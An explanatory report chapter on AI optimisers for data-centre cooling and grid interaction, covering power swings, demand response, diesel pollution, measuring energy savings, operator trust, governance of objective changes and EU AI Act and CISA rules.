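AI training can disturb the grid even when nothing has failed. Thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then wait while they exchange results, so the whole cluster's power draw rises and falls with each step. Meta's engineers reported in 2024 that these swings reached tens of megawatts during training of the Llama 3 models. In 2025, engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia warned that swings at certain frequencies could damage grid equipment, because generators and their shafts have natural frequencies at which small pushes build up.

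One remedy is to waste power when the chips would otherwise be waiting, either by having software give them useless arithmetic or by having the chip hold its power above a set floor. Suppose a cluster draws 100 MW for 70% of each step and 40 MW for the rest, an average of 82 MW. A floor of 90 MW shrinks the swing from 60 MW to 10 MW, but it raises the average to 97 MW, so the same training uses 18% more energy. If the extra electricity comes from a gas plant that emits 0.4 tonnes of CO<sub>2</sub> per MWh, the floor adds 144 tonnes a day.

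An optimiser told to minimise energy or carbon would switch that floor off. The wasted energy would hardly affect PUE, because the useless arithmetic counts as computing. The floor has to be set as a limit on the swing in power draw that the energy optimiser can't trade away.

Storage wastes much less energy. A battery that held this cluster at a steady draw would supply an average of about 12.6 MW over the whole step and recharge from the grid in the quiet phase. If it lost 10% of the energy passing through it, the cluster would need less than 2% more energy. But batteries cost money and wear out. Nvidia has built a smaller store, about 65 joules per chip, into the power supplies of its GB300 systems, and reports that this and related features cut peak demand on the grid by up to 30%. Sixty-five joules can fill a gap of 650 watts for a tenth of a second. Longer pauses, such as when a job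 stops to save its progress or crashes, need a larger battery or a controlled ramp. PJM plans to develop limits on how fast large computing loads may ramp, but its November filing doesn't include them.

### Cutting load on request

A sudden loss of load is harmful mainly because nobody planned for it. Three weeks before the July event, PJM had asked for a larger drop. During a heatwave on 2 July, it called on customers who had agreed to cut their use and expected reductions of about 6,113 MW (PJM, 2026). It called for about another 5,037 MW the next day. Customers had 30 minutes to two hours to respond, and some cuts on 3 July were due to last from noon until 9 p.m.

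Those figures are what the firms that manage the customers said they could deliver, before anyone checked the meters. They also cover every kind of customer, so they provide little information about data centres. Data centres have good reasons to be flexible, since some of their work can wait, but there is still little evidence from working sites.

The best-known trial took place in Phoenix in May 2025, when Emerald AI, a start-up, worked with Oracle, Nvidia and the local utility on a cluster of 256 AI chips. Its software cut the cluster's power by 25% for three hours during high demand. Users had sorted their jobs by how much delay they could accept, from jobs that could not slow down at all to jobs that could lose up to a tenth, a quarter or half of their speed. The software slowed or paused only the flexible jobs, and the team reported that every job stayed within its agreed allowance.

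That measurement comes from real hardware, but a cluster of that size draws only a few hundred kilowatts, about one ten-thousandth of what left the grid in July 2026. The result also depends on the mix of jobs, because a site that mostly answers users' questions would have had less work to slow down. Google has cut the power its machine-learning work uses during three grid events in Nebraska, but has not published how large the cuts were.

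If an operator is paid to draw less electricity from the grid, how it does so also matters. Slowing jobs reduces total electricity use, whereas starting the diesel generators gives the same reading at the grid meter while the computing continues unchanged.

### Backup generators and local air

Diesel exhaust contains soot and nitrogen oxides, which damage lungs and hearts, and backup generators release it near the ground and often near homes. If all the load that left the grid on 22 July had run on diesel for half an hour, the generators would have produced about 1,900 MWh. At the US limit for a common older class of large engine, 6.4 grams per kWh, they would have emitted roughly 12 tonnes of nitrogen oxides and unburnt fuel. The true figure is probably lower, since batteries carried the load at first and some of it returned to the grid sooner. Newer engines with exhaust treatment emit about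 a tenth as much.

Researchers at Caltech and the University of California, Riverside, estimated in 2024 that backup generators at Virginia's data centres could cause $220 to $300 million of health damage a year, including about 14,000 cases of asthma symptoms. They assumed that the generators emit 10% of what their permits allow. Nobody had measured that share across the state, and the total rises or falls in proportion to it. The estimate therefore suggests only that the cost may be large enough to include in the optimiser's objective.

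A carbon term won't stand in for it. A tonne of CO<sub>2</sub> does the same damage wherever it comes from, whereas the harm from soot depends on who lives downwind. So an optimiser that moves work to the lowest-carbon site can raise health costs. Here are two invented options for running a job that needs one megawatt-hour:

| Power plant that responds | Carbon (t) | Carbon damage at $190 a tonne | Health damage | Total |
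|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas plant beside a city | 0.50 | $95 | $60 | $155 |
| Less efficient gas plant in open country | 0.60 | $114 | $20 | $134 |

A carbon-only optimiser chooses the plant beside the city. That choice avoids $19 of climate damage but adds $40 of health damage, all of it to people who have no say in where the job runs. The same can happen when a company chooses where to build. Often, reducing carbon also improves the air, because coal plants tend to be worse for both climate and health. But an operator can't know which case applies without checking air pollution separately.

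### Prices, rules, signals and joint control

Let *c*<sub>i</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>) be site *i*'s own cost of taking action *x*<sub>i</sub>, and let *H* be the harm that all the sites together do to others. Each site left alone minimises only its own *c*<sub>i</sub>. What everyone affected would want is

$$\min_{x_1,\dots,x_n} \; \sum_i c_i(x_i) + H(x_1,\dots,x_n)$$

Charging each site for the harm that a little more of its action causes, ∂*H*/∂*x*<sub>i</sub>, can lead the sites to this answer. This works for harm that builds up steadily and can be measured, such as pollution or the cost of new power lines. PJM has proposed a step in this direction. According to The Business Times' *Biggest US power grid proposes plan to regulators to cut wait times*, it wants to study new power plants and new large loads together, which would show how much of a grid upgrade is due to data centres and let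 states and utilities bill them for it. An industry group objects that a combined study could cause longer delays.

Fees are a poor way to prevent sudden disconnections. Suppose 40 sites of 100 MW share a grid that can safely lose 2,500 MW at once. The first 25 sites to disconnect do no serious harm and the 26th may cause a blackout, but they all disconnect within moments of each other, and no operator can tell in time how many others have already left. A fee high enough to deter the 26th would be far too high for a site that left alone. Requiring every site to stay connected through ordinary faults avoids this problem. Owens (2026), in *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds*, similarly argues for regulating how data centres operate as well as what they pay.

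PJM wanted large new users to bring extra power or risk being cut off first in an emergency. FERC rejected that part of the plan because states decide which customers lose power first, Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* reports. PJM kept a register of large users, which opened on 12 October. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) describes proposals from six regional grid operators. Flexible service for loads that can cut back is a common tool in these proposals, but they differ on costs and on who gets cut, so a company with sites in several regions may need different limits in each.

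Shared signals, such as a published price or carbon rate, leave the decision with each site and need little new law. But similar optimisers respond to them in the same way, as when the simulated Texas sites all chose the same cheap hours. A poor signal can also reward a site for shifting a burden to others instead of reducing it. In a test-system study that Shi and Yan summarise, shifting load by average carbon signals left total emissions almost unchanged or slightly higher, while about 1% of the accounted emissions moved to other consumers.

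Joint optimisation would solve the whole problem above in one calculation that includes the grid's limits and the sites' needs. It is the only one of the four approaches that can coordinate 40 sites so that they don't all ramp up at midnight. But it needs cost and workload data that companies guard closely, and it gives one piece of software influence over gigawatts of load, so an error in its objective would affect every site. A less ambitious version is probably more practical. Each site could send the grid operator an estimate of how much load it can move and for how long, and the operator could send back a schedule with a maximum draw and ramp rate for each hour. The site's own optimiser would be free to choose any plan within those limits. The ride-through settings would stay in separate equipment that neither the site's optimiser nor the operator's could change.

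## Checking the results and deciding who may change the objectives

A grid operator can read a site's power draw from a meter, but an energy saving has to be estimated. The saving is the difference between what a plant used and what it would have used under another controller, and the second figure, called the baseline, cannot be measured.

Last month's energy use is the easiest baseline and often a bad one. Suppose engineers fit a formula to a cooling plant's records from before the optimiser arrived:

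$$B = 2{,}000 + 0.15\,L + 100\,W$$

In September, the cooling plant used 7,600 kWh a day, with the computing equipment using 24,000 kWh a day and an outdoor wet-bulb temperature of 20 °C. The optimiser took over in October, when the wet-bulb temperature was 10 °C, and the plant used 6,200 kWh a day. The optimiser saved 6%, because the plant would have used 6,600 kWh a day in the same weather under the old controller. The rest of the 18% drop from September came from the cooler weather.

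The load in the formula also has to be something the optimiser can't change. If the optimiser runs the rooms warmer and the servers' own fans draw another 60 kW, *L* rises by 1,440 kWh a day. The formula predicts that the old controller would have used 216 kWh more, so the optimiser gets credit for a saving that doesn't exist, and the comparison leaves out the fans' extra 1,440 kWh. Engineers can avoid both errors by using the chips' power as the load and comparing the whole site's energy use.

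Switching controllers on alternate days, as in the BCOOLER trials, exposes both to similar weather, so the comparison relies less on a formula. At a site with an ice tank, one controller can leave the tank empty for the other, so it is safer to switch every week or two and record how much ice is left at each switch. Engineers should also retune the old controller before the trial. Otherwise they may credit the optimiser with correcting a bad setpoint that a technician could have fixed quickly.

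A smaller expected saving requires a longer trial. If daily energy still varies by about 5% after adjusting for weather and load, running each controller for 45 days measures the saving to within about 2 percentage points. Running each for a week measures it only to within about 5 points, which can't distinguish a 4% saving from none. Real trials need to be longer than these figures suggest, because a fault or an unusual workload affects several days in a row.

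### What Google's 40% and 15% measured

A percentage saving means little unless the reader knows what it is a percentage of. A 40% cut in cooling energy reduces a site's total energy use by 14% if cooling accounts for 35% of the total, but by 4% if cooling accounts for 10%. Even at a single site, a 20 kW saving can be a large or small percentage, depending on what it is compared with. These figures are invented.

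| Compared with | Power before (kW) | Saving of 20 kW |
|---|---|---|
| Fans in the air-cooling units | 50 | 40% |
| All cooling | 200 | 10% |
| All overhead | 300 | 6.7% |
| Whole site | 1,300 | 1.5% |

The most quoted figures in the field come from a post by Evans and Gao (2016), *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*. They reported a 40% reduction in the energy used for cooling at a live data centre, and equated it to a 15% reduction in "overall PUE overhead" (PUE minus 1). These figures imply that cooling made up about 37.5% of the overhead, and that electrical losses and other inefficiencies made up the rest.

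Google's sites averaged a PUE of about 1.12 at the time. At that PUE, cutting the overhead by 15% lowers it from 0.12 to 0.102 and reduces the site's total energy use by 1.6%.

Other publications have misreported the 15% as a much larger saving. eWeek's *Google Taps AI to Cut Energy Used to Cool Its Data Centers* (2016) described it as a cut in overall energy use, and Data Centre Magazine (2026) described it as a 15% improvement in overall PUE. A site with a PUE of 1.12 could not improve by that much, because its PUE would fall to 0.95, and no site can use less energy in total than its computers use.

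The evidence in the post is a graph of one typical day, in which PUE drops sharply when the software's recommendations are switched on and jumps back when they are switched off. That is good evidence that the software had an effect, and better than a comparison of two different months. It doesn't establish a yearly saving, and the post describes the result both as "up to 40 percent" and as something the system achieved consistently.

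Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (August 2026) notes that people still cite Google's result as a benchmark. It cautions that reported double-digit savings aren't always directly comparable and may give operators little indication of what they could save at their own sites. To estimate that, an operator should ask a supplier for kilowatt-hours, a list of the metered equipment, the dates of the trial and the state of the old controller.

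### Measures that the optimiser doesn't pursue

Google trained its neural networks to predict PUE and also judged the result by PUE, so the result couldn't reveal a fault in the measure. To find such a fault, an operator needs a few readings that aren't part of the objective.

| Measure | How to take it | What a bad trend may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal reserve | Minutes the rooms take to warm up with a chiller off, on a mild day | The plant saves energy by keeping less cooling ready |
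| Equipment starts | Starts per week for each chiller and pump | Savings come at the price of wear |
| Water | Monthly litres at the site's main meter | Evaporation is replacing electricity |
| Alarms | Number and length of each type, and every change to a threshold | The plant runs closer to its limits |
| Manual overrides | Hours in manual control, with the weather and the reason | Staff distrust the optimiser in some conditions |

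Wear from extra chiller starts can cost more than the electricity an optimiser saves. The optimiser in the October example saves 400 kWh a day, worth $14,600 a year at 10 cents per kWh. Suppose it also starts chillers six times a day, up from twice under the old controller, and each start causes $20 of wear. The extra starts would cost $29,200 a year, twice the value of the electricity saved.

Alarm counts can mislead because staff can lower them by raising the thresholds. Overrides can also distort the measured saving. Suppose the optimiser saves 15% whenever it runs, but staff take over in the hottest tenth of the hours, when the plant uses a fifth of its energy. The saving over the whole period is then 12%. Engineers should therefore include the overridden hours in the optimiser's result, much as medical researchers keep patients who stop taking a drug in the group assigned to it.

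A large energy saving makes it tempting to explain away a bad reading, so it helps to agree before the trial how much drift in each reading should trigger an investigation. If a reading gets worse, the operator can add it to the objective or set a limit on it. That reading is then no longer an independent check, and the operator needs another.

All of this depends on sensors. In Uptime's 2026 survey, Donnellan and colleagues asked operators about the quality of their operational data for the first time, and 93% were very or mostly confident that it was accurate. But many operators admit in private that they don't trust their data. Pipe and chiller sensors disagreed in Luo and colleagues' plants, which is a reason to check the readings before relying on that confidence.

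### How far operators trust AI

Uptime also asks operators which decisions they would let AI make, assuming it has been adequately trained on historical data. Smolaks (2025) discusses the 2025 answers in *Lack of trust will hinder adoption of AI-based controls*, and Donnellan and colleagues compare them with the 2026 answers.

| Task | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing sensor data and alarms | 73% | 71% |
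| Predictive maintenance | 70% | 65% |
| Writing operating procedures | 55% | 55% |
| Controlling equipment, such as setpoints | 35% | 31% |
| Staffing and shifts | 21% | 24% |
| Changing the configuration of equipment | 14% | 16% |
| None of these | 6% | 9% |

Each survey had a little over 600 answers to this question, so the fall from 35% to 31% and the rise from 14% to 16% could each be due to chance. The ranking of the tasks is more reliable, with operators trusting AI far more to read the plant's data than to run the plant.

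The answers are hard to interpret because Uptime didn't specify a type of AI. Donnellan and colleagues suspect that reports of AI errors elsewhere have influenced operators, and expect opinions to shift once more operators have used specialist tools. Smolaks lists invented answers from generative AI among the common objections. That is a good reason to check a procedure written by a language model, but it doesn't apply to a small neural network that maps temperatures to fan speeds. Operators also worry about losing control, not being able to see how the software reached a decision, and who is accountable for the outcome.

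The financial argument for caution is stronger at a small site. One extra $400,000 outage every 27 years would cancel the $14,600 annual saving above, even before counting wear. A site that saves a hundred times as much can pay for far more testing and protection. This may partly explain why, according to Smolaks, some of the most advanced pilots are run by cloud and colocation companies, which can repeat a success across many buildings.

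Smolaks regards cooling control as one of the most promising uses of AI, with proven efficiency gains but little support among operators. Vigilent, a company that has applied machine learning to cooling since 2008, says its product has never caused an outage and that its fail-safes restore full cooling if the AI has a problem. This is the supplier's own account, though it covers a long period. Public evidence from operators is scarce, partly because those with working projects don't want to give away an advantage.

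Refusing to let AI control any setpoints seems too cautious for a plant with narrow ranges, independent interlocks and a working fallback. Reluctance to let it change the plant's configuration is easier to defend. Smolaks knew of no product in 2025 that could reconfigure electrical and mechanical equipment by itself, and such software would have to account for the layout of the whole facility.

A common compromise is to let the software advise staff without controlling the equipment. This saves less than giving it control, but staff can compare its proposals with their own decisions before they hand anything over. It probably suits a trial period better than permanent use, because Google's operators found it laborious.

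### Keeping staff able to take over

Operators' loss of skill is a more lasting problem than distrust. An optimiser makes the routine adjustments that teach operators how a plant behaves, then returns control to them when a sensor fails or the weather leaves it with no permitted action. After a few years with few problems, the operator on shift may have to handle very difficult conditions with little practice.

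Uptime Institute's *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (2026) calls skill decay an often-overlooked operational risk. It also says AI tools could simplify some jobs and help operators fill entry-level vacancies faster, which would be useful because more than half of the operators in the 2026 survey had trouble finding qualified candidates. But a site that hires less experienced people because the software can handle the work will depend on the software more. Operators also seem to have become less hopeful that AI will reduce human error. The share who see a lower risk of human error as a benefit of AI fell from 51% in 2025 to 40% in 2026, a drop too large to be chance.

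Switching the optimiser off on scheduled days would show that the old controller still works and supply fresh data for the baseline, which otherwise goes out of date as servers and equipment change. If the optimiser saves 10% of the plant's energy, switching it off one day in every 14 would forgo only about 0.7%.

Such days test the old software more than they test the staff. The staff also need drills, such as starting a spare chiller by hand or working out which of two sensors is wrong. A simulated plant is the right place for the dangerous drills.

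### Who may change what

Changing an objective can alter a plant's behaviour as much as replacing a machine, yet it may take only one edit to a number in a file. In the earlier choice between three cooling settings, raising the price of an overheating minute from $1,600 to $1,700 moves the plant straight from the cheapest setting to the most expensive one. A workable division of authority might look like this:

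| Change | Who decides | What comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Settings within approved ranges | The optimiser | Automatic checks on each action |
| Return to the old controller | Anyone on shift | Nothing |
| Weights and prices | The site manager, with finance, operations and sustainability staff | A replay of past data that shows which decisions would change |
| Limits and ranges | The engineer responsible for the equipment, plus a second engineer to loosen one | The replay and feasibility tests used for the original limits |
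| Interlock trip points | A protection engineer with no energy target to meet | The manufacturer's figures and a physical test |
| A new or retrained model | The plant's engineers, on the supplier's proposal | A period in which the model sends no commands |

Not everyone should be able to tighten a limit, because a stricter limit is not always safer. It can leave the optimiser with no permitted action, or reduce one danger while increasing another. Colder water, for example, protects the servers but brings the chiller closer to freezing. If an operator is worried during a night shift, going back to the old controller is usually better than tightening a limit, provided that the old controller can handle the conditions.

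When a model is retrained every day, as BCOOLER was, engineers can't take weeks to approve each version. They can instead approve the retraining procedure and a fixed set of test cases that every new version must pass before it controls the equipment. The cases should include hot days and failed machines, because a version can perform better on average but worse in those conditions.

People who gain from a saving shouldn't measure it. A supplier that takes a share of the savings has a reason to prefer a baseline that overstates them, and an energy manager with a PUE target has a reason to loosen a temperature limit. Both can propose changes, and an AI agent can draft them, but the agent's account should not be able to approve them or edit the record.

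The record of each change should give the old and new values, the reason, the names of those who proposed and approved it, and the effect they expected. People will want to skip the expected effect, but recording it lets an engineer notice, a month later, that a change meant to save water has doubled the number of chiller starts. The system should keep the previous version so that staff can restore it in one step.

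Staff should be free to override the optimiser first and explain afterwards whenever they see a danger to people or equipment, or readings that make no sense. If they must first justify the lost saving to a manager, some will wait too long. Each override needs an end time, when someone must either renew it or return control to the optimiser. Without one, an override can outlast the emergency, as MISO's orders to power plants did in September 2025.

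A yearly review of the objectives is a sensible minimum, but some events can't wait for it:

- a new electricity tariff or a change in the carbon signal
- new servers, cooling equipment or sensors
- a wider operating range for the optimiser
- an outage or a near miss
- a bad trend in one of the independent measures, or repeated overrides for the same reason

A tariff change is easy to overlook because the plant looks the same. But after a switch to hourly prices, an objective that used to save energy may lead the AI to make ice at night.

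### The EU AI Act

In the European Union, the legal requirements for an optimiser depend largely on whether it counts as a "safety component". The AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in running electricity, heating, gas or water supplies, road traffic or critical digital infrastructure. The requirements for high-risk systems include risk management, technical documentation, event logs and human oversight.

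The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrote that definition in the Act. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. A new paragraph excludes systems that serve only non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, efficiency or automation, but the next paragraph reverses that exclusion for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

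An operator therefore can't settle the matter by describing the software as an energy saver. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the test based on consequences can cover systems that at first seem unrelated to safety. It is less clear how the Act treats an optimiser that could only wreck a chiller, because the general definition mentions property but the paragraph that brings optimisers back into scope doesn't.

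The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, give examples of which infrastructure systems count as high-risk, summarised in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. The infrastructure category applies only to systems used by organisations that their governments have designated as critical entities, so the same software can be high-risk at one data centre and not at another. AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre is high-risk. So is AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights, but not AI that only offers insights about traffic flow. Forecasting demand to optimise a power grid falls outside the category if separate systems handle the core safety functions, as does predictive maintenance on a gas pipeline if the existing safety systems keep working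 independently.

By that reasoning, a cooling optimiser with independent interlocks and a reliable fallback probably isn't high-risk, though it could be if it replaced those protections. Separate interlocks are good engineering anyway, and they may also save the operator a lot of paperwork.

| Type of system | High-risk rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Safety components in critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
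| Safety components in regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in service before the relevant date | Only after a significant change to their design |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest, if already in service |

The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. It also treats machinery separately, requiring the Commission to add AI safety requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another delay, since the new dates are fixed and don't depend on technical standards being ready. For an optimiser already in service, a good record of changes would help show whether its design has changed significantly. Routine retraining is easier to defend as normal operation than giving the optimiser a new objective and direct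 control of more equipment.

### Guidance from the US and its allies

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* is advice and creates no legal duties. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued it on 3 December 2025 with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology means the computers and controllers that run physical equipment.

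Cyber Compliance Watch summarises the guidance's four principles. Owners should understand the risks particular to AI in these systems, consider carefully whether a use is justified and how to protect its data, set up governance with continuous testing, and build in safety practices such as human oversight and incident plans. The second principle is easy to neglect once a supplier has promised a saving. At a small plant where retuning a rule would bring most of the benefit, the right decision may be not to install AI.

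CISA and its partners warn that process models can drift over time and that safety processes can be bypassed. Restricted accounts and separate interlocks guard against bypasses. Drift is harder to notice, because a model can keep producing plausible setpoints long after new pumps or fouled pipes have made its predictions wrong. Running the old controller on some days would help reveal drift, since the measured saving would tend to shrink from one comparison to the next.
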